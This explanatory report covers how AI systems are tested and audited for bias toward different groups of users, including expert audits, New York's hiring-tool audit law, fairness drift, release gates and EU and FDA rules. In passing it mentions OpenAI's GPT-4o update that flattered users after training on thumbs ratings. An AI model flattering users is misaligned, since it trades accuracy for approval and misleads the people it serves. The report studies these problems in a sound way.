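Many bias tests check how a model assesses someone other than the user, such as a job applicant. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that these tests can miss how the model treats the user. A model could assess Black applicants fairly and still give Black users vaguer career advice.

Users can reveal their identity through names and other surface markers, writing style, and direct statements such as "I am gay". Many assistants now remember information between conversations, so a cue that a user gives once can affect answers weeks later. A test that sends a single message with a stated identity covers only direct statements, which may be the kind of cue that developers have trained the model to handle most carefully.

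Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues to a user's identity: names, dialect, previous conversations and a memory note stating the user's race and gender. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal problems to three models, including GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or white users got better outcomes. A test using only one cue disagreed with most of the other evidence about race 32% of the time. That figure measures inconsistency rather than error, because the majority of cues could be wrong.

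A model can also treat dialect speakers differently without identifying their race. When asked to guess users' race from messages in African American English, OLMo 2 never guessed Black. Yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice.

Asking a model what it has inferred about a user is an unreliable test. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested models on constructed conversations in which users mentioned foods or hobbies stereotypically associated with a group. When asked directly about the user's identity, the models named that group no more than 2% of the time. The study also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the user's identity from a model's internal activity. After conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for one model, Gemma 2, predicted an Asian user 98.8% of the time,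 compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations.

Those conversations were artificial and full of stereotypes. A more realistic method is to take real conversations from people who have stated their demographics, add the same question to the end of each, and compare the answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) did this with PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations from 75 countries, and found that the answers differed between groups. The method is still partly artificial, because the added question may have nothing to do with the conversation and is worded the same way for everyone.

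In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three models with PRISM and a second dataset, and measured the size of the differences. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360. On yes-or-no questions, the groups never differed by more than about 2.5 answers out of 50. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000, and their topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

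This is the best evidence that bias in ordinary conversations may be much smaller than dialect tests suggest. But each test used only one earlier conversation, while an assistant with memory can draw on many.

A model's memory of a user can make its answers less accurate. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, using questions whose answers should not depend on the user. They added invented user profiles to the models' memory, some describing privileged people and others disadvantaged people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91% of the questions right without a profile, 80% with a privileged profile and 77% with a disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%, 82% and 77% in the same conditions. Several other models showed no significant gap between the two kinds of user. The profiles were deliberately extreme, so everyday memories might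 produce smaller gaps.

### Whether fixing the failures helps elsewhere

Developers can train a model on the failures that testing finds, but passing the same tests afterwards may show only that the model has learned those examples. Scores on a fixed set of tests can therefore keep improving while similar failures remain. This is one possible explanation for Törnberg's contrasting results on names and dialect.

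The clearest evidence that fixes can generalise comes from AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained two models on failures from six topics, then tested them on separate, harder datasets. One model judged whether two questions meant the same thing, and the other judged whether a text was positive, negative or neutral.

| Training data added | Matching questions, accuracy | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
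| None | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| CheckList templates | 32.9% | 63.0% |
| AdaTest, several rounds | 53.8% | 67.0% |

The improvement seems to have come from repeating the search for failures after each fix. In one case, a sentiment model treated neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on examples of this failure, it also classified "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The next round of testing exposed the new mistake, and further training corrected it. Models trained only on failures from the first round tended to get worse on other topics. These results concern general language skills, though, and the researchers did not measure whether gaps between groups of users narrowed.

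Attempts to remove bias directly have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the difference between dialects shrank for about half of the 12 traits it rated. When it rated them side by side, the difference grew for eight of the 12, so the training had not taught the model to ignore dialect in general.

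Fang and colleagues had more success with a broader kind of example. They trained two small models on 500 general questions paired with irrelevant user profiles, and the training favoured correct answers that ignored the profile. On the emotional understanding test, a different task, the advantage for privileged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4 in one model. In the other, it fell from 5.5 points to −2.3, so disadvantaged users did slightly better. Both models also became somewhat worse at following instructions.

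Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant information about users may therefore work better than correcting its ratings one pair at a time, but the evidence is limited to two small models. None of these experiments trained a repaired model further on user feedback, so they don't show whether the repairs would last.

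## Audits by people who know the field

Test sets and adversarial prompts catch only what someone has decided to count as an error. If a test measures the wrong thing, a model can pass it for every group and still treat one of them badly. An expert audit brings in people who work in the field, such as doctors, teachers or employment lawyers, who can ask whether the test measures the right thing.

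### Cost as a stand-in for need

US hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many hospitals and insurers use software to decide who needs one most. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, with records from 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software gave every patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3% for the programme.

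The score predicted how much the patient's care would cost. There was some reason to use cost, since sick people generally cost more to treat and hospitals keep good billing records. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its prediction errors group by group would have shown little wrong.

The researchers compared the scores with patients' health instead. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimated Black patients' need.

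To estimate how many places Black patients lost this way, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

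The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. In total, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the model's inputs unchanged.

This is some of the best evidence that an expert audit can reduce a disparity, although it comes from past records and doesn't show who got into the programmes afterwards. Retraining the old model on newer bills would probably not have helped, because those bills would have contained the same spending gap.

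### Plausible answers and missing local facts

Harmful answers from language models are often hard to catch because they look well informed. For example, doctors use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and older versions adjust the result if the patient is Black. If a chatbot recommends an older version, it is citing a real formula that doctors used for years. Only someone who follows the field would know that the newer, recommended formulas leave race out.

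Other answers fail because they lack a local fact. Google researchers wrote a test question about an 18-year-old in the Sarh area of Chad who has a fever, an itchy rash and a burning swelling on the leg, and who fetches water from a stream. The intended diagnosis is Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water. The same symptoms in Paris would suggest a different diagnosis, so it takes a specialist to recognize that a counterfactual pair that changed only the patient's location should get two different answers.

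### The parts of an audit

Auditors first decide which version of the product, which uses, which groups and which harms to examine. Of the 14 specialists whom Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed, nine said that fairness depends on the use case, and eight wanted audits to be as comprehensive as possible. Freiberger and Buchmann criticise existing fairness audits for checking outputs against mathematical definitions without examining how the organisation built and runs the system.

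Which of those questions an auditor can answer depends on what they have access to. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records they needed to discover that a risk score predicted cost. Someone who could only type prompts into a product could not have discovered this. For a product that learns from its users, an auditor would also need the feedback data and a record of which version was live when.

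The company then chooses experts and gives them a rubric, a fixed set of questions to answer about every item. A question like "Is this biased?" is too vague for them to answer consistently. They should also rate blind, without knowing which model or version wrote an answer or seeing each other's scores. Otherwise they may favour the version they expect to be better.

Next comes measuring how far the experts agree, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Both find 90 unbiased, both find 2 biased, and they disagree on 8. They agree 92% of the time, but most of that is easy agreement about harmless answers. Statisticians correct for agreement by chance:

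corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Randolph's kappa assumes that raters guessing between two options would agree half the time, so an observed agreement of 0.92 gives (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from how rarely these raters report bias, and is about 0.29. The same ratings look excellent on one measure and poor on the other, so reporting only one can mislead.

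Finally, someone must be obliged to respond to what the auditors report. The expert testers who thought that OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update felt slightly off had no power to stop it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, recommend that every published audit name the people responsible and explain how the organisation decides what to change.

### EquityMedQA: three kinds of rater

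*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed public example of such an audit. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google, tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's language model for medical questions. They built seven sets of difficult questions, together called EquityMedQA.

| Dataset | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 questions | Openly hostile or misinformed questions, often with typos |
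| EHAI | 300 questions | Well-meant questions on topics with known health gaps in the US |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 questions | Questions that people wrote to target the model's earlier failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 questions, 661 of them rated | Questions that Med-PaLM 2 generated from the same failures |
| TRINDS | 106 questions | Tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Hand-written pairs that differ in identity or context |
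| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Pairs of the same kind that Med-PaLM 2 generated |

The 17,099 ratings came from 11 physicians, 262 members of the US public and nine specialists in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health between groups). Five of the equity specialists also had medical training.

The researchers developed the rubrics with a panel of equity experts and a group of physicians, using several rounds of trials. The rubrics cover six kinds of bias: inaccuracy for some groups, leaving groups out, stereotypes, ignoring social causes of ill health, accepting a biased premise, and withholding information or opportunities from some people. Raters use one rubric to assess a single answer and another to decide which of two answers to the same question is more biased. They use the counterfactual rubric to judge whether the ideal answers to a pair of questions should differ, whether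 the actual answers do, and whether the two answers together show bias.

Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to the difficult EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. They differed from physicians more on some questions than on others.

| What they rated | Physicians who reported bias | Equity experts who reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to EquityMedQA questions | 14.1% | 12.6% |
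| Answers to a mix of ordinary and hostile questions | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Hand-written counterfactual pairs | 12.7% | 18.3% |

The percentages are shares of ratings. On the mixed questions, equity experts reported bias almost three times as often as physicians. On the EHAI questions, they more often reported inaccuracy and omission of particular groups. Physicians reported more bias than equity experts did in answers to ordinary health questions and to questions the model had generated.

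The choice of experts would also have affected a decision about which model to release. On ordinary questions, physicians saw no difference in bias between Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor in 96% of comparisons, but equity experts preferred the newer model in 19.3% of comparisons and the older one in 2.0%.

Members of the public rated only the mixed questions, three answers each, and reported bias more often than either group of professionals. Younger people reported it more often than older people, and Black participants more often than white participants, while men and women did not differ significantly. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may bring a broader range of experience, or may be more inclined to report bias when a question needs expertise they lack. The study can't determine which explanation is right because there was no agreed right answer to check against.

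### What the experts missed

A smaller test shows that expert raters also overlook known errors. The researchers gave Med-PaLM 2 nine questions about racial myths in medicine, and five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. One answer repeated the false belief that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert reported it. Most raters also failed to report bias in answers that recommended the older, race-adjusted kidney formulas.

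This matters for how an audit combines its ratings. If each rater has a 20% chance of noticing an error, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five notices it, but only a 6% chance that a majority does. A majority vote would nearly always discard the correct minority. But acting on any single report would produce more false alarms. If each rater wrongly reports bias in 3% of sound answers, at least one of five will do so for 14% of them. A sensible compromise is to treat one report as a reason for a closer look, ideally by someone who specialises in that condition.

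Most of the EquityMedQA answers had only one rater from each professional group, so the true rate of bias could be well above 12% to 14%. The median rating took little more than a minute, and one physician rated 3,006 items. Pfohl and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause of missed errors. The reported rate could also be too high, because the rubrics covered only bias and raters may have used them to mark answers that were bad but not biased.

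The rubrics still seem to have been worth the effort, because raters who used them reported substantially more bias than earlier raters who answered one general question about it. But the study did not test ways to reduce bias, such as training a later version of the model on the experts' findings.

### Whose judgement an expert panel represents

Experts usually apply written guidelines, which may fit some groups' sense of harm better than others'. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of AI-generated images. Trained experts marked each image as safe or unsafe. Members of the public, recruited in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, scored the same images for harm from 0 to 4.

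If a group judges severity the way the experts do, the experts should call the images it scores 3 unsafe more often than those it scores 2. This relationship was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters. Among East Asian raters as a whole, experts were not consistently more likely to call an image unsafe as its score rose from 1 to 3. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because both groups distinguished the images experts called safe from those they called unsafe about as well as other groups did.

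Replacing the experts with a general crowd would not have solved the problem. When the researchers used the other public raters' judgement as the standard, Black raters matched it least closely. Mishra and colleagues think the experts' guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups more thoroughly than a crowd does. In a separate set of 107,620 online comments, religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters also matched the crowd's judgement of severity less closely.

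These findings show that an expert panel can leave out some groups' judgement of how serious a harm is, even when every member follows the guidelines correctly. They don't show that the experts were wrong about any particular image, or why the groups disagreed. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measure to exclude raters who disagree, and recommend talking to people to find out why they disagree.

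That is a good argument for involving affected people before the rubric is final, since raters can report only the harms the rubric lets them record. It is a weaker argument for letting them replace professionals, because a patient can say that an answer is demeaning, or assumes they have a car and health insurance, but can't be expected to know that a kidney formula is out of date.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

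New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, makes bias audits compulsory for software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. Enforcement began in July 2023.

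The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result. It also does not require a check of whether the tool predicts something relevant to the job, the kind of check that exposed the problem with the health-risk algorithm. The law does not cover age or disability.

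*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found only 13 different audit reports and 13 of the required notices. These counts don't show how many employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The title refers to cases where an audit is missing and an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or its tool was exempt.

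Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications. 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and all of these low ratios concerned race, or race and sex combined.

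Even the better-looking results were often unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the tool could have selected from 40 to 90 of 150 women, giving an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Calculated this way, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, but when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was still 28%.

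The prescribed method can also miss disparities in whom employers select. For tools that score applicants, auditors report how many people in each group score above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

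The law also lets employers use data pooled from other companies, or invented test data when there is too little real data. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which tend to look fair to every group whatever the tool does.

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline never reached the responsible department. City staff found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted its technology office.

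The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more capacity to act on them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Employers now have more reason to publish an audit, but there is no evidence yet that the hiring tools have become fairer.

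### When an audit leads to a repair

The two clearest repairs followed audits that no law required. One was Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of the health-risk algorithm, and the other was Gender Shades, after which the companies it had named reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. In both cases, outside researchers chose the question and published the answer, and researchers measured the disparity again after a change. Public embarrassment may not be essential, since the manufacturer of the health-risk algorithm worked with Obermeyer and colleagues even though they did not name it. We can't tell from two successes which condition mattered most, and audits that companies ignore are less likely to become well known.

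New York's version was weaker on each of these points. Freiberger and Buchmann cite a definition of third-party auditors as people with no contractual relationship to the organisation they examine. Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor and could look for a more lenient one next time. One auditor's reports stated whether a tool had passed, and Gerchick and colleagues found none that reported a failure. Publication on employers' own websites was also unreliable, because some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same address.

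A promise to follow up is not enough either. In a separate review of the New York City government's own use of AI, the comptroller found in 2026 that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*). Laws can forbid the harm itself as well as require disclosure, as Illinois has done since January 2026 by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

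Annual audits could in principle show whether a disparity stays small as a tool changes. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 New York reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, and some of the later reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the year before. The reports often did not identify the version of the tool, so when a ratio changed, readers could not tell whether the software had changed or only the applicants.

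## Keeping the checks working as the model keeps changing

A test or an audit covers only one version of a product. Yandex Music updates its model every ten minutes, so the version that passed may have been replaced before anyone reads the results. Freezing the model doesn't fully solve this, because its users keep changing.

### Fairness drift in three surgical models

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defines fairness drift as performance that changes over time by different amounts for different groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues tracked it using records from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models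 at three-month intervals across nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023.

One copy of each model stayed frozen. Software tracked the other copy's calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match real rates. When calibration worsened across all patients, the software could adjust the predictions using recent cases. Over the ten years, it adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

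In 2013 the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Its accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, until it was less accurate for them than for white patients, and this new gap widened. A test in 2013 would not have revealed it. The updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three frozen models. Updating returned the gap to about its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

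The frozen pneumonia model seemed to become fairer only because its calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. The updates helped men more than women, so the gap remained. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because the data included about ten times as many operations on men.

Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, but the true risk has fallen to 8% for men and is still 10% for women. If men are 90% of patients, the average risk is 8.2%, and the simplest correction lowers every prediction by 1.8 points. The error for men shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, while the error for women grows from zero to 1.8.

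The choice of metric also mattered. At the start, all three models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, probably because fewer women had complications and correctly predicting no complications raises accuracy. But the share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model caught was about 18 points lower for women, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model served women better.

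The study is exploratory, and it tested many trends without fully correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers ran the models on past records, and the updates used patients' outcomes rather than users' reactions, so the study contains no feedback loop. It therefore shows that disparities can grow without a loop, and that updates aimed at the whole population don't reliably stop that growth.

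### Remedies that researchers tested for only one round

A remedy for bias can also lose its effect as the model is retrained, but few studies run long enough to show this. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 127 studies on popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. Of those studies, 115 used fixed data and did not consider model updates. The paper also cites a 2022 simulation of software that suggests new contacts on a social network, which showed that remedies can work at first and then fail after many rounds of retraining.

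Remedies for bias can become inadequate, possibly because developers tune them once and leave them. Suppose a company adds 10 points to one group's scores to cancel a 10-point disparity, and a feedback loop then adds 2 points to the underlying disparity in every round. After five rounds, the same correction leaves a disparity of 10 points.

Among 347 papers, Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies that had tested a remedy through repeated updates. Fourteen used only simulations, seven used only live users and three used both. Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, so they can't show whether the bias stayed down. Of the ten studies with live users, only three measured fairness.

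Even the studies that measured fairness often did not compare groups of users. The most common measure was the Gini coefficient, which shows how unevenly something is distributed, such as recommendations among items. Some measures concerned people, such as how far down a list of music recommendations the first female artist appeared. The search covered two main databases and a few preprints, so it will have missed some studies, but the shortage of long-run evidence is probably real.

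### A release gate with a frozen baseline

A company that keeps updating its model needs a fixed baseline to compare new versions against. Before the first update, it can save the approved model, a test set labelled by people, and the model's results for each group. The baseline may itself be biased, so the company should check it for serious disparities before making it the standard.

Every later version then has to pass a release gate for each group. If the gate only limits how much worse a group does than with the previous version, small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose group B makes up 5% of users and loses one point of accuracy with each update, while everyone else gains 0.2 points. The table compares a gate that allows a loss of up to one point from the previous version with one that allows a loss of up to two points from the baseline.

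| Version | Other users | Group B | All users | Gate based on previous version | Gate based on frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 90% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 90.2% | 89% | 90.1% | pass | pass |
| Update 2 | 90.4% | 88% | 90.3% | pass | pass |
| Update 3 | 90.6% | 87% | 90.4% | pass | fail |
| Update 10 | 92.0% | 80% | 91.4% | pass | fail |

With the first gate, group B's accuracy falls by ten points and its wrong answers double, even though every update satisfies the rule and average accuracy rises. The second gate blocks the third update, and version 2 stays live until developers fix the problem.

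The baseline also makes a slow loss of accuracy easier to detect. Suppose 4% of the answers to 680 test questions change between right and wrong from one version to the next. The change in accuracy then has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point loss could easily be chance. If such losses add up over many versions to ten points below the baseline, the total is too large to be chance.

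The company still needs to compare each new version with the previous one. If group B's accuracy had first risen to 95%, a single update could cut it to 88% and still pass the baseline gate. For medical devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. A company can also raise a group's baseline when that group's results improve, as long as it never lowers the baseline.

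The gate also needs a rule for uncertain results. If it blocks only losses that are statistically certain, it will let through larger losses for the groups with the fewest test examples. A stricter gate releases an update only if the whole margin of error lies within the permitted loss. But with 680 examples per group and a permitted loss of two points, any one group's result would block a harmless update about a quarter of the time. With ten groups, only about 5% of harmless updates would pass. A strict gate therefore needs a larger test set. With 2,720 examples per group, 99% of harmless updates would pass.

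### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

An update that passes the gate can go to a small random share of users first. This protects most people from a bad update, but it may reveal little about small groups. If a company with 100,000 users releases an update to 1% of them, the trial will include about 50 people from a group that makes up 5% of users. To compare groups, the company has to run the trial longer or include more people from small groups. It also needs a measure of success that it did not use in training. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the GPT‑4o update and to measure success in its trial.

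After the full release, the company keeps measuring results for each group. It should count the people who leave as well as those who stay. If 600 of 1,000 users in a group are satisfied and 300 of the other 400 leave, the group's satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 86% even though no one has become more satisfied.

If a group's results get worse, running the frozen model on the same new cases helps explain why. Suppose the frozen model's accuracy is 90% on the original test and 85% on the new cases, where the live version's is 84%. The updates then account for one point of the six-point loss, and changes in the cases account for the other five. Earlier versions may still have caused some of those changes through a feedback loop.

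Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The company should decide in advance how large a loss will trigger one, because people under pressure to keep a popular update can find reasons to wait. Going back one version may not be enough. In the table, returning from update 10 to update 9 would recover only one of the ten points that group B lost. The company also has to remove or mark the feedback it collected while the faulty version was live, or the next version will learn from it.

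Sometimes the safest choice is to switch the model off. According to Davis and colleagues, a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, issued 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic because of changes in patients, and its users temporarily disabled it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves open whether and when a change in fairness alone should lead to a pause.

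A gate can catch only the problems its tests measure. The health-risk algorithm that predicted cost instead of need could have passed a gate based on prediction error at every update. The company therefore also needs triggers for a new expert audit. Good triggers include a change in what the model predicts or which feedback it learns from, a launch in a new country or language, a cluster of complaints that the tests don't explain, and a group's results approaching the limit. A fixed date is also useful, in case none of these happens.

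There is little direct evidence on how well this procedure controls a feedback loop. Stoecker and colleagues classify remedies that change the data, the model or its output, but they have no category for release gates. The arithmetic shows why a fixed baseline should limit a measured loss, but companies might still choose poor measures or ignore the gate.

### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers use it to make a decision. Suppose an update harms a group but has a 10% chance of passing the gate by luck. If developers submit up to ten slightly different versions, each with an independent 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Developers can also study the failures and train on similar examples, which improves the score without necessarily helping other users in the group.

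The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people who develop the model. If a manufacturer plans to use the same test data several times, the FDA asks how it will keep its developers from learning too much about the data and the results.

Adding examples from the product's own traffic can make the test set worse. As Stoecker and colleagues point out, including a recommender's selective feedback reinforces the bias in the evaluation. Counting suggestions as correct because users accepted them can also inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and each quarter the company replaces a random fifth of the test set with accepted suggestions. The measured accuracy rises to 84% after one quarter and 93% after five, even though the model hasn't improved.

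New test items should instead come from the whole population the product is meant to serve, including people who have stopped using it and cases the system rejected. People should label the items without seeing the model's answers. The company can keep the items hidden from developers, use them for one decision and then make them available for training. In the example of the harmful update, requiring any version that passed to pass again on new items would reduce the chance of releasing the update by luck from 65% to 6.5%.

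Keeping some of the old items is still worthwhile because they make results comparable over time. They can also reveal whether developers have tuned the model to the test. If the frozen model scores 90% on both old and new items, but the current one scores 90% on the old items and 84% on the new ones, the current model is probably tuned to the old items.

Testing ten groups on 2,720 hidden items each would take 27,200 new labels per test, which is impossible to do for every update when a model changes every ten minutes. A company could run an automatic gate on every update and use hidden items once a month, always comparing the latest version with the baseline. A harmful update could then go unnoticed for up to a month, so the company would also have to limit how far the model can change between monthly tests.

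### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that do arise.

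Article 15(4) covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not an ordinary music recommender. According to Meding, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. A frozen model falls outside the rule even if the gap between its results for different groups grows, as it did in the surgical study. It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its maker retrains it every few months and releases a new version.

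Other duties fill part of this gap. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights throughout a system's life and examine their training and test data for bias. Article 72 also requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release. Even so, the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) finds a regulatory gap for emergent bias, which appears only once a system is in use.

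Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For some products the provider can do this itself. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This makes frequent updates practical, but much then depends on how carefully the provider wrote the original plan.

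The main high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

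Systems on the market before those dates generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The explanation in the amending regulation doesn't make clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. The answer could determine whether the feedback-loop rule applies to a product that learns from its users.

The amendments also affect monitoring and group-by-group testing. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans and must instead publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Companies whose systems are not high-risk may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provision mentions cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but it doesn't oblige these companies to look for bias.

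Companies must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects people's privacy but could make repeated testing harder. A company that deletes its group labels after correcting bias in one update will need another lawful way to test later ones.

As Meding points out, the Act does not define bias, and it leaves the details of testing for discrimination to standards bodies. Article 15(4) sets no fairness metric or maximum disparity, and it does not require providers to compare a new version with the original. A provider could adopt a much weaker procedure than the one described here for group B and still argue that its measures were appropriate.

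### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the FDA has a bigger role before the first update. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell an AI device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one.

The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will make them. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and the combined effect of all the changes. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting limits on how far the device may change.

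In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will ensure that its training and test data represent the patients who will use the device, for example by race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. It also asks whether the data adequately represent identifiable subgroups, including combinations such as older women, and how the manufacturer will reduce bias that retraining may introduce. The manufacturer's plan can include a change meant for one subgroup, such as retraining on more data from patients who were scarce in the original set.

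The manufacturer has to define the passing standard in advance. If an update fails and the failure can't be resolved, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the result and not release the update. The manufacturer should also monitor safety and effectiveness after each release, and may need to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

This is more specific than the AI Act and includes several parts of the update procedure, such as a fixed baseline, a release gate and protected test data. But the guidance is mostly recommendations, and manufacturers may use another approach that meets the law. The FDA's current edition dates from August 2025.

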